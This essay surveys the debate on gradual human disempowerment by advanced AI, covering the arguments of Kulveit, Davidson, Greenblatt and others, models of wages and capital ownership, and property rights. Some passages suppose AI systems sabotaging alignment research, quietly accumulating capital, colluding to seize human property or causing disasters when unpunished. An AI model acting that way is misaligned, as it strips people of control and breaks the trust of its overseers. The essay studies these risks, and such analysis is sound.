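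Duvenaud gave Wiblin an example of how this might end. A family has given up on taking part in the economy and lives comfortably on an acre of land. For a long time nobody minds, because the machine economy has plenty of room to grow. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce, which creates a conflict over the acre. It could instead run millions of simulated minds, which may by then seem more sympathetic and more deserving than the family. The rest of society comes to see a few humans with an acre to themselves as selfish and decadent, and this change in culture makes it respectable to take their land.

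Losses of economic and political influence can reinforce each other. Suppose people lose one point of economic influence. Each point of economic influence lost reduces their political influence by *a* points, and each point of political influence lost reduces their economic influence by another *b* points. The first economic loss leads to a second of *ab* points, then a third of (*ab*)², and so on. If *ab* is between 0 and 1, the total economic loss is 1/(1 − *ab*) points.

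| *a* | *b* | Total economic loss from an initial loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1 | grows until nothing is left |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

So economies and governments can affect each other without causing a collapse. When the connections are weak, the feedback adds a third to the original loss and then fades. In the last row *a* is negative because people who lose income organise and gain political influence, so they win back part of what they lost. Kulveit and colleagues make a plausible case that *a* and *b* will be positive and may be large, but they don't measure either.

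Tom Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they start out healthy. David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, thought they could, but said they could just as easily make one another worse. He mainly fears that the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible will become popular.

### Misalignment, or power for a few

Davidson set out his wider objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he described as rough notes after a couple of days thinking about the argument. He likes the point about culture, but he thinks the most convincing versions of the story turn into one of two more familiar dangers, misaligned AI systems or a small group of people ending up with all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those.

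Davidson agrees that states have less reason to look after citizens whose work has no value. This explains how most people might lose their influence, but not how the people at the top would. By his count, dozens of people control the few leading countries and companies. Like Shulman, he expects aligned AI advisers to warn these leaders in time. The leaders also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to punish them later. He finds it hard to see, concretely, how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all end up powerless.

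Davidson made a similar argument about culture. He said that AI may produce most of it, but people with money will decide what sells. He also expected people whom an AI manipulates or addicts to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish. Kulveit replied that this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture, when culture largely creates them. He gave the example of anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate on American Twitter and are run by people in India and Pakistan with hardly any money. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce the culture. Duvenaud didn't find this reassuring, since people already produce clickbait for money, and companies that own such systems would compete to make the most effective clickbait.

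Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. While people were losing influence, they could set millions of very fast AI researchers to work on alignment. If those systems were aligned well enough to make real progress, each generation would help align the next. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power. He allows that the systems might neither help much nor hide anything, but he expects people to notice this.

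Davidson objects to treating gradual disempowerment as a separate danger, but he sees a serious risk that a few hundred people could keep control of the world while several billion lose it. He accepts that this could happen without a coup, because the elite need only let markets and culture take their course. Whether the danger is separate matters for deciding what to work on, but people outside the elite would lose control either way.

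He then tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In his scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their systems for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they put some of their effort into pointless aims of their own. People who use them still gain an advantage over people who don't, so users learn to approve of these aims, or at least to stop asking about them. AI that gives blunt warnings about the future sells badly. People who see the problem still have to use the same systems to keep up. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use an AI that diverts more than 99 per cent of the value to itself and returns the rest to its owner.

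In this version the elite is too large and divided to coordinate easily. Its members aren't going to die, so they have no urgent personal reason to act, and many sincerely believe that nothing valuable is being lost. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He doubted it partly because cultures often change when an older generation dies, which he didn't expect to happen here. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that old people usually lose their cultural influence well before they die, once they stop working and fall out of touch, and that the same would happen to almost everyone.

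### Who the AI systems would work for

Kulveit rejected the choice Davidson offered between misaligned AI and power for a few. He said his scenarios hold even if AI is aligned in the ordinary sense, meaning it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. In his view, they would fail only if "aligned" meant something far more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson replied that even ordinary alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

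Kulveit expects large organisations to use aligned AI systems that serve the organisation rather than any person in it. He gave Davidson the example of an AI that runs a government. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions that none of them made or could change, which leaves nobody with real power. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would fight to prevent. He therefore thinks the AI is more likely to serve the institution.

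Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why a system that faithfully served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, made the same objection more forcefully. He thinks people who run organisations are too shrewd to hand them over to an AI with a fixed mission. He expects shareholders, directors and ministers to vote to keep their power. Ordinary people could have AI representatives too. Honest AI systems would tell anyone who asked where an arrangement was heading, and Greenblatt finds it very hard to believe that nobody powerful would ever ask.

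Kulveit thinks this exaggerates how much control leaders have even now. A prime minister or chief executive gets money and status from an institution and in return mostly does what keeps it going, often without noticing. Kulveit also imagined how a well-behaved AI adviser might answer someone who asked whether people were losing control. It would politely confirm that they were, and that only a massive reform of government could prevent it. It would then explain that it couldn't help destabilise the government, which would be illegal, and that other AI systems loyal to the government were watching, before offering some advice on mental health.

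The joke suggests checking who in a real organisation can change the AI's instructions, and what they need in order to do it. If a board can rewrite them by majority vote after an honest briefing, Greenblatt is probably right about that company. If a change needs approval from a dozen other systems, each protecting its own department's rules, Kulveit's picture looks more realistic. Nobody in this exchange offered evidence about which arrangement is becoming more common.

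### Whether leaders would act on a warning

Krueger could easily imagine how the leaders might lose power. They would face real trade-offs between the near and distant future, and some would accept a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI took over. Each one who accepted would put pressure on the others, because a leader who fell behind now would have little say later. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains, which has no obviously correct answer.

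Krueger reduced the problem to two teams of people and AI systems, A and B, in a contest that only the stronger will survive. The people in A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B give the same instruction, but insist that they must still be in charge at the end. He expects A to win, with its people no longer in control.

The outcome depends on how much B loses by keeping its condition. Greenblatt sees nothing wrong with letting AI systems make all the decisions, as long as people ultimately get to spend the profits. On that view, B could also let its AI run everything for the week, hand the winnings back afterwards, and lose very little. Krueger answers that people need good evidence before they can safely trust an AI that far. Getting that evidence takes a lot of work even if the AI happens to be perfectly aligned, so a team that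 skips it will move faster. This resembles Critch's story of the boards that gave up human review, except that here the careful team is slower because it checks the AI before trusting it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worried that good advice won't help people who lack the wisdom to use it. His example was Hugo Chávez, who could have consulted the best economists and been told that price controls would harm Venezuela. Chávez either didn't ask, didn't listen or had other aims. People attached to a belief may avoid asking an AI whether it is true, or choose an AI that agrees with them. Byrnes was unsure how much weight to give this worry, because he also accepted the optimists' point that people don't want bad things to happen and would ask a good AI how to prevent them.

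Leaders have surely ignored excellent advice many times, but rarely a warning that they were about to lose everything. Davidson similarly thought advisers might well fail to give enough warning of relative disempowerment, where people live comfortably but in a much worse future than they could have had. But he found it harder to believe that everyone could be about to die without being warned.

### What happened to the kings

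When Davidson asked about the people at the top, Kulveit answered that formal power can become empty. Many things in the United Kingdom are still done in the King's name, including tax collection by His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kulveit traces that agency back to bodies that collected customs duties in about the 13th century, when the king had a lot of say in how they worked and could spend the money. Today the king has almost none of that power. People might one day hold a similar position in an economy that collects income on their behalf.

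A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against the wishes of Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded. James II also defied Parliament, and lost his throne to a successor who accepted much narrower powers. The American colonies won their independence from Britain in a war, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. After these defeats, British monarchs gave up the rest of their powers when Parliament asked. In the reader's view, the equivalent for AI would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others then surrendering peacefully, which is much closer to the usual story of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

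The objection is right about the turning points. Even the customs, Kulveit's own example, were a source of conflict between Charles I and Parliament before they went to war. But the objection explains the later period less well. No British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708, and the monarchy's influence kept shrinking for two centuries without another revolution. The memory of earlier violence probably helped, but so did the growth of parties, ministries and a civil service that governed without the monarch. The history therefore supports Kulveit's claim that a ruler can keep the title and lose the power, but not the idea that this tends to happen without force or the threat of it.

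Another reader complicated the comparison by arguing that medieval kings never had the power they claimed. They depended on wealthy nobles, who tolerated a king because the royal court settled their disputes. The nobles could remove him if he became unpopular enough. On this account, later kings lost their justification when they tried to exercise the power that kings had held only formally.

The reader who had brought up the violence also saw a peaceful influence. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the aristocrats who read them came to agree that the aristocracy should have less power. AI systems that wrote most of what people read might similarly persuade people to give up power. But few writers as witty as Voltaire would defend the aristocracy, whereas capable AI will make good writing cheap to produce. Even if groups who want people to stay in charge pay for only 1 per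 cent of the AI systems that produce culture, their work might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and readers might prefer its message.

Duvenaud also compares humanity's position to that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and often knew the new entrepreneurs personally, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. Matthew Barnett drew the opposite lesson from the same case in a comment on the essay by Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow and that few people now regret the aristocracy's decline, so a peaceful decline of humanity might also be good from an impartial point of view. The comparison supports his conclusion only if the newcomers' lives have value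 and they leave the old elite alone, as industrial England largely did.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that people might keep a small share of the wealth forever, and that the outcome was "definitely not a foregone conclusion". He still put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. That figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, since he thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some influence and then either fail to align a more powerful AI or lose to a much faster takeover.

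### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Some governments already depend little on taxpayers because they get most of their income from selling oil or minerals. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a partial preview of how people could lose influence. If this comparison is right, these governments should be less answerable to their citizens.

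Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income. Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, and they can spend more on internal security. Oil wealth may also fail to produce the educated, specialised workforce that pushes for democracy elsewhere. The explanations about security and the workforce are closer to Kulveit's argument than the one about taxes, because they concern force and the need for skilled people.

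*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) disputed the finding. Comparing countries with one another can mislead, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods to see what happened as their reliance on oil and minerals changed. They found that greater reliance did not promote dictatorship in the long run and, if anything, did the opposite.

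So the evidence that oil makes governments less democratic is contested, and oil is a very imperfect guide to AI in any case. Every oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Oil removes one reason a government needs its people, whereas sufficiently capable AI would remove nearly all of them. A finding that oil does little harm would therefore be only weakly reassuring about AI. Both studies also measured how democratic countries were, not how well people lived. Some Gulf monarchies provide generously for citizens who cannot vote them out, which looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment.

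The order of events may matter as much as the source of the money. Norway was a stable democracy with strong institutions long before it found oil, and it remains one. A country whose institutions already answer to voters might likewise keep them accountable when AI income arrives. But the institutions would have to survive without the human work that has sustained them so far. Norway's experience can't show whether they would, because Norwegians still run the country.

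### What users already hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using an automated tool that protects users' privacy. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the other two researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

By one definition, a person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting jobs first when they don't believe jobs should come first. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't reflect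 what they think. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is no more disempowered than before.

The most common severe risk was distorting the user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which makes harm more likely but isn't itself a harm. The risks were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the messages didn't sound like them.

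Most of these figures describe the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did next. Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different set of conversations, on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the users who give feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more.

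Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer, like those developers use to train chatbots, sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. This is a small, real example of the problem in Part I of Christiano's essay, because approval in the moment is easy to measure and differs from what people would want on reflection. The ratings also bear on Davidson's hope that buyers will choose AI that is good for them, since users in some of these conversations seem to prefer AI that is not.

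But the study measures individual users, not societies. Someone could think clearly in every conversation with an AI and still lose their job and political influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection between the individual and societal effects. Before AI competes with people on its own, people working with AI will compete with people working alone. If those using AI win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their values less faithfully, the economy and culture will increasingly drift away from what people value. They present this as a possibility, and their data don't show it happening.

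### Whether people would put up with it

Most of this debate treats the public as passive. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects to that in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In Kulveit's version, he says, people look on as a society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

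Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include hunger strikers, people who try to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on its use. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. He imagines two opposing camps forming, people whose living depends on AI and people it has pushed aside.

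People's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI could also cause a sudden upheaval before the technology itself does, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter rules and a tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese government tightly controls both companies and public debate. A global and permanent loss of influence seems less likely to him than countries taking different paths.

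However, resistance is easier to predict than success. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, as the studios needed screenwriters whose work they couldn't yet replace. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of influence.

Duvenaud expects a public reaction but thinks it could make things worse. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, he told Wiblin, a state that allowed as much disruption as it does now would collapse. Governments would therefore restrict civil liberties, and they would no longer have to let people move about freely to get to work. Jedlička thinks economic losses could lead people to organise and win political influence, which makes *a* negative in the earlier table, while Duvenaud fears that protesting would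 cost people the influence they still had. Which of them is right may depend on when people organise, since a government that still needs their labour and taxes has much more reason to give way.

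## Whether owning capital would protect people who no longer work

If machines did all the work, people who owned them could live on the profits, much as retired people live on their savings today. Economists often give this answer to fears about AI and jobs. It works only if most people own enough to live on, and if others still respect their property rights once these owners have no work to offer.

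### What would happen to wages

How much people need capital depends on what they could still earn. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every kind of paid work. It models work as a large set of tasks that differ in complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. Automating some tasks makes the economy more productive, which at first raises wages. As automation goes further, displaced workers compete for fewer remaining tasks, and wages fall. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment in equipment that makes the remaining work more valuable. If automation outpaces this investment, wages can fall even though some tasks always stay with people.

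The outcome depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If enough of them always remain, output and wages can rise forever, at about the pace of the past century in rich countries. Wages collapse if these tasks run out. In the most aggressive scenario, automation is complete within five years. Nobody has measured how complex the hardest tasks are for machines, so the model can't show which outcome is more likely.

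Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. A person's wage then approaches the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If an accountant's hour takes $30 of computing power to reproduce, nobody will pay the accountant more than $30 for it. Suppose one unit of computing power could reproduce the work of everyone alive. Once the economy runs on 99 other units, people earn 1 per cent of all income, and once it runs on 9,999, they earn 0.01 per cent. Their share falls because the rest of the economy grows, even though their pay doesn't fall. In Restrepo's model, average wages stay above their level before AGI. He also thinks people may keep many of their present jobs because, as Fortune (2026) reported, much of today's work may not be important enough to spend computing power on.

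Matthew Barnett reaches a much bleaker result by including something that nobody can make more of. Barnett, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard equation for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (including AI workers), *K* is capital and *W* is land, or any other scarce resource in fixed supply. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while technology and land stay the same, each worker's wage is multiplied by *n*⁻ᶜ. With *c* = 0.05, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages by 29 per cent, and a 41 per cent improvement in technology would restore them. With *c* = 0.2, the same expansion cuts wages by 75 per cent.

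Barnett thinks better technology may well keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, scarce land starts to drive wages down. If all workers were human, starvation would eventually make them scarce enough to stop the fall. With AI workers, wages could keep falling past that point, because AIs can go on working for the price of their energy. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100.

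Workers keep their pay in Restrepo's analysis because computing power can expand without running into any other limit, but lose it in Barnett's because computers and farms compete for the same land and energy. The two economists differ mostly on how soon physical resources become scarce. Both expect work to provide only a tiny share of total income if AI can do everything.

### Why people could have jobs and still starve

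People would always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, meaning they would give up less to do it than machines would. This is a common reply, but comparative advantage guarantees much less than it seems to.

Suppose a computer can produce either 100 reports or 1,000 designs in an hour, while a person can produce one report or two designs. The computer is better at both, but it gives up ten designs for each report it writes, while the person gives up only two. The person therefore does better by writing reports and buying designs. If an hour of computing costs a dollar, the computer can supply reports for a cent each, so the person earns at most a cent an hour. That cent buys ten designs, five times what the person could have made in the same hour. Trade has made the person much better off, but they still earn too little to buy enough food.

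The principle shows that both sides gain by trading, as Barnett points out, but not that the gain covers the cost of food. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention a popular comparison between people in such an economy and ants, with which an AI might find it worthwhile to trade because its own time has better uses. They suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of this idea. Even this idea assumes that dealing with the ants takes no time or resources. Duvenaud told Wiblin that firms run by machines might find people too slow and unreliable to involve at all. Wages could hold up better if governments restricted competition from AI or customers were willing to pay extra for human labor, and Barnett allows for both.

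### Who would have something to live on

Hanson divides the world after such a change into the AIs, the people who own things AIs need, and everyone else. Owners can prosper even if they never work again. Everyone else is in trouble, and Hanson observes that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages. He has long recommended insurance, and explains how it would work in *Robots-Took-Most-Jobs Insurance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

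The plan starts with a broad mix of investments, such as funds that hold shares and property around the world. A seller splits each investment into two certificates. If automation suddenly takes most jobs before a set date, the first certificate turns into the whole investment; otherwise, the second does. Exactly one will pay, so the pair is always worth as much as the investment. Workers buy the first kind, and investors who think the danger is remote buy the second at a discount. The trigger might be a fall in labour force participation from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in less than ten years. The certificates' prices would also indicate how likely investors thought such a fall was.

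Hanson estimates that if the risk is 1 per cent a year, insuring a $30,000 wage costs about $300 a year. But at those odds, $300 buys a payout of $30,000, or one year's wages. To draw $30,000 every year, a worker would need a fund of $150,000 if investments earned 20 per cent, or $600,000 if they earned 5 per cent. The fair premium would then be $1,500 or $6,000 a year. Many people could still afford $1,500, and returns could well be high in an economy full of robots. But a decline that took fifteen years wouldn't trigger the suggested policy. The plan also needs buyers, and Hanson writes that he has yet to persuade any of the people he knows who worry about AI to pursue it.

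Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are less worried in *Life after work*. Their company, Mechanize, wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in the answer. They expect wages to collapse while most people become far richer, and compare humanity's future position with that of citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They calculate that if automation raised American output tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

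They concede that people with very little capital might starve, but think the danger is small in rich democracies, where public social spending has risen over a century from less than 10 per cent of national income to between 15 and 35 per cent. That rise happened while governments still needed their citizens' work, so it may not continue once governments no longer need it. Qatar's citizens also control the police and can send a troublesome worker home.

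*Life after work* also suggests that even a small amount of capital will probably be enough for a comfortable retirement, but this depends on the owner being able to wait for it to grow. At a return of 20 per cent, $100,000 provides $20,000 a year. Someone with $10,000 would have to leave it untouched for nearly thirteen years to reach $100,000, with no wages to live on in the meantime. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. With nothing to invest, these people would need public money or charity, however fast the economy grew.

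### Inequality among the owners

In a December 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate in fewer and fewer hands. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital used to need workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated more hammers, returns on capital fell and wages rose. This correction to the concentration of wealth stops if robots can use the hammers instead.

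Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income would be about as unequal as wealth is now, or more so. Trammell and Patel imagine an income Gini coefficient of 0.95, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63. The gap would also keep widening, because the rich usually save at a higher rate and earn higher returns. Eventually nearly everything would belong to those who started out rich, saved the most and invested for the longest term.

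Most people's savings are also in the wrong kinds of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mainly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorest half own 1 per cent. Many of the fastest-growing AI firms aren't publicly traded, so small savers can't invest in them directly. Since 2000, privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent. Duvenaud similarly worries that people might be barred from the best investments, and he adds that anyone who lost their savings would have no wages to start again with. Trammell and Patel also say that a family that spends its fortune can hardly ever recover.

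They conclude that only a steep tax on capital, or something close to it, could keep inequality within limits. The tax would have to cover most of the world, because robot factories can be built anywhere once they don't need local workers. An investor who sends all new investment abroad needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home if returns are 5 per cent, and a year if they are 100 per cent.

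Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that workers' share of income would fall to zero only in the extreme cases where people had no comparative advantage over machines in any task or capital kept growing without limit. Capital could grow without limit only if the return on new machines always exceeded what savers demand for waiting plus the cost of wear and obsolescence. Fast progress makes this harder, since each generation of machines makes the last one obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose about 30 per cent of their value a year. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60 or 70 per cent, and until then a tax on capital would reduce investment and hurt workers.

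Albrecht's point matters a great deal for tax policy over the next few decades, but it is less comforting if AI can do everything. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection about that case. In *Dos Capital*, he accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but points out that they also assume, without saying so, that people will go on owning most of the capital and that everyone will respect their claims to it indefinitely. If both assumptions held, inequality wouldn't trouble him. He would happily live without ageing on a thousand times his present wealth while somebody else owned a galaxy, and he thinks a very small tax could give everyone a comfortable life.

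### Whether people would keep their share

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that people would keep owning most of the capital, even if nobody stole it. Like Duvenaud, he cites the landowners of the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. He attributes their decline partly to a change in which kind of capital was valuable. Factories and railways grew much faster than farm rents, and much of the gain went to new firms that had started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Diversifying would not fully protect owners from such a change, because even today nobody can buy a share in every start-up.

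The landowners' experience also shows why owners rarely capture everything their capital produces. A medieval lord knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus. He did not know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist, who did, could keep the earnings above the rent. Millidge expects AI agents to know more than their human investors in the same way, and so to accumulate capital of their own. If newcomers gained 1 per cent of the original owners' share in each round of growth, those owners would have half their original share after 69 rounds. If newcomers gained half in each round, the owners would have less than 1 per cent of it after seven rounds, and faster growth would make each round shorter.

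One good objection to the comparison is that the people who overtook the landowners were free to keep their wages and profits, whereas an AI system that belongs to someone has no right to keep what it earns. An AI that competes with millions of copies of itself would also earn barely more than it costs to run. AIs would need some other way to start building wealth, such as the agency rents discussed earlier, gifts from their owners, or a legal right to own property. Millidge himself sees little economic reason to build fully independent AI agents. He expects them to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from AIs gradually being given more autonomy, and he wants people to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own running costs. Mowshowitz thinks AIs would find it hard to do business without owning anything, but that if they could own capital, they would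 end up with all of it.

A small initial share of capital can become a large one simply because its owners spend less of their wealth than others do. Suppose people own 95 per cent of all capital and AIs own 5 per cent, and both earn 20 per cent a year, compounded continuously. People spend 5 per cent of their wealth each year and AIs spend 1 per cent, so people's wealth grows by 15 per cent a year and AIs' by 19 per cent. People start with 19 times as much as AIs, and this ratio shrinks by 4 per cent a year. The shares therefore become equal after ln 19 / 0.04, or about 74 years, by which time people's wealth has grown about 60,000-fold.

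People in this example would be rich, but they would have lost ownership of half the world. Their share falls faster than in Christiano's calculation about savers because they spend 5 per cent of their wealth, which is a quarter of their income, whereas his less thrifty investor spent only 5 per cent of income. If people spent 1 per cent of their wealth, as the AIs do, their share would never fall. Some families and trusts might manage that, so the most frugal people could keep their share while nearly everyone else's dwindled.

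Owning capital is also different from controlling it. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and anyone who invests in hundreds of firms has little reason to study any one of them. Millidge expects this gap in knowledge to be far wider when AIs run the firms, so people might lose practical control long before they lose legal ownership. But he thinks most people could live in great abundance during the decades or centuries this takes, and would probably keep political power longer than economic power.

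### If land and energy run short

The 60,000-fold gain is in things that robots can make, which do not include land. Total wealth grows about 118,000-fold over the same 74 years. If land prices rose as fast, all of humanity's capital would buy only slightly more than half as much land as it did at the start.

The danger depends on how much of the world's income goes to the owners of land and other natural resources. Trammell and Patel put this share at about 5 per cent today. They think it could stay low for a long time, but would presumably approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. The table continues the example and shows how much of the world's land and energy people could rent with their entire budget.

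| Years | People's share of wealth | Most they could rent if resources earn 5% of income | Most they could rent if resources earn 50% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | all of it | 48% |
| 74 | 50% | all of it | 25% |
| 129 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 188 | 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 246 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Whether half a per cent of the world's land and energy would feed everyone depends on how people grew their food by then. Land and energy would stay plentiful for a long time, and until they became scarce, even a small share of wealth would secure a lot of farmland. After that, the same share would be much less adequate. Returns would also fall as growth ran into physical limits. If they dropped to 3 per cent, people who went on spending 5 per cent of their wealth each year would lose 2 per cent of it a year, halving it about every 35 years, and their disempowerment would become absolute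 rather than only relative.

Someone who already owned a farm and a power supply could ignore the market, as long as nobody taxed or seized their property. People could prepare for scarcity by buying farms and power supplies early, or by passing laws that reserve them for human use. Either way, others would have to respect the arrangement even when the land was worth far more as a site for computers.

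### Why AIs might respect human property

Hanson considers a collapse of property rights, one of the three worries in his 2017 poll, unlikely. He and Barnett both point to retired people, who own a great deal and produce little. Younger people could easily overpower them but don't. Anyone who robs a pensioner risks prison. A whole generation that wanted to rob them would have to weaken the laws that protect its own savings, and each person who joined in would have reason to fear becoming the next target.

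Barnett extends the argument to AIs that don't care about people at all. An AI roughly as capable as a person might want only to own as many paperclips as possible. If the law lets it earn money and buy them, it does better by trading than by stealing, because its owners or the police may shut it down if it steals, and then it will get no more paperclips. He therefore favours giving such AIs some legal rights, including the right to own property, so that they have something to lose and less reason to deceive people or escape.

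One critic replied that punishment deters only those who expect it. An AI that could profit from a disaster might secretly cause one if it thought it would probably get away with it. The critic also argued, as Yudkowsky had in 2008, that AIs that don't care about people could all gain by combining against humans. Their rule against robbing members of the group would then protect all the AIs but no humans. Mowshowitz expects something like this if AIs get impatient, since powerful groups have often taken the property of weaker ones while respecting each other's. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares human legal title to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

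The more AIs stand to gain from seizing people's property, the less the fear of a bad precedent restrains them. Suppose any seizure carries a 2 per cent chance of starting a conflict among the AIs that destroys half of what they own, an expected loss of 1 per cent of their wealth. If people own 90 per cent of everything, seizing it multiplies the AIs' wealth by ten, and the expected loss is trivial by comparison. But if people own 1 per cent, the gain is only about as large as the expected loss. On these invented numbers, the retiree argument is strongest when people have already become relatively poor. It is weakest when people still own most of the world but can no longer defend it, though early on AIs may be too weak to attempt a seizure.

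Property also needs a state that will enforce it. Trammell and Patel hope that people could keep a say in government after their work has lost its value, because power may come from the ability to destroy as well as the ability to produce. They suggest that, with some imagination, societies could keep enough destructive power spread among citizens for each to demand a say. Kulveit replied in a comment that the obvious weapons, such as engineered viruses, threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If these weapons did give ordinary people leverage, such a state would have a reason to want fewer people. Kulveit's argument seems stronger, since a threat that mostly endangers other humans is a poor way to bargain with machines.

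### What has happened to rich people who were weak

Many people have owned property they could not have defended by force. Children who inherit fortunes can't vote, fight or manage their money, and courts in most rich countries protect them well. Foreigners own houses and shares in countries where they can't vote. Pensioners are less helpless than the comparison with AI suggests, because they vote in large numbers.

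Other owners did much worse. Philip IV of France expelled the Jews from his kingdom in 1306 and took their property. The next year he arrested the Knights Templar, a military order that had become a major banker and was owed money by him. One seizure did lead to another, which fits Hanson's argument, but Philip targeted another vulnerable group rather than landowners in general. The people best able to stop him had little reason to think they would be next.

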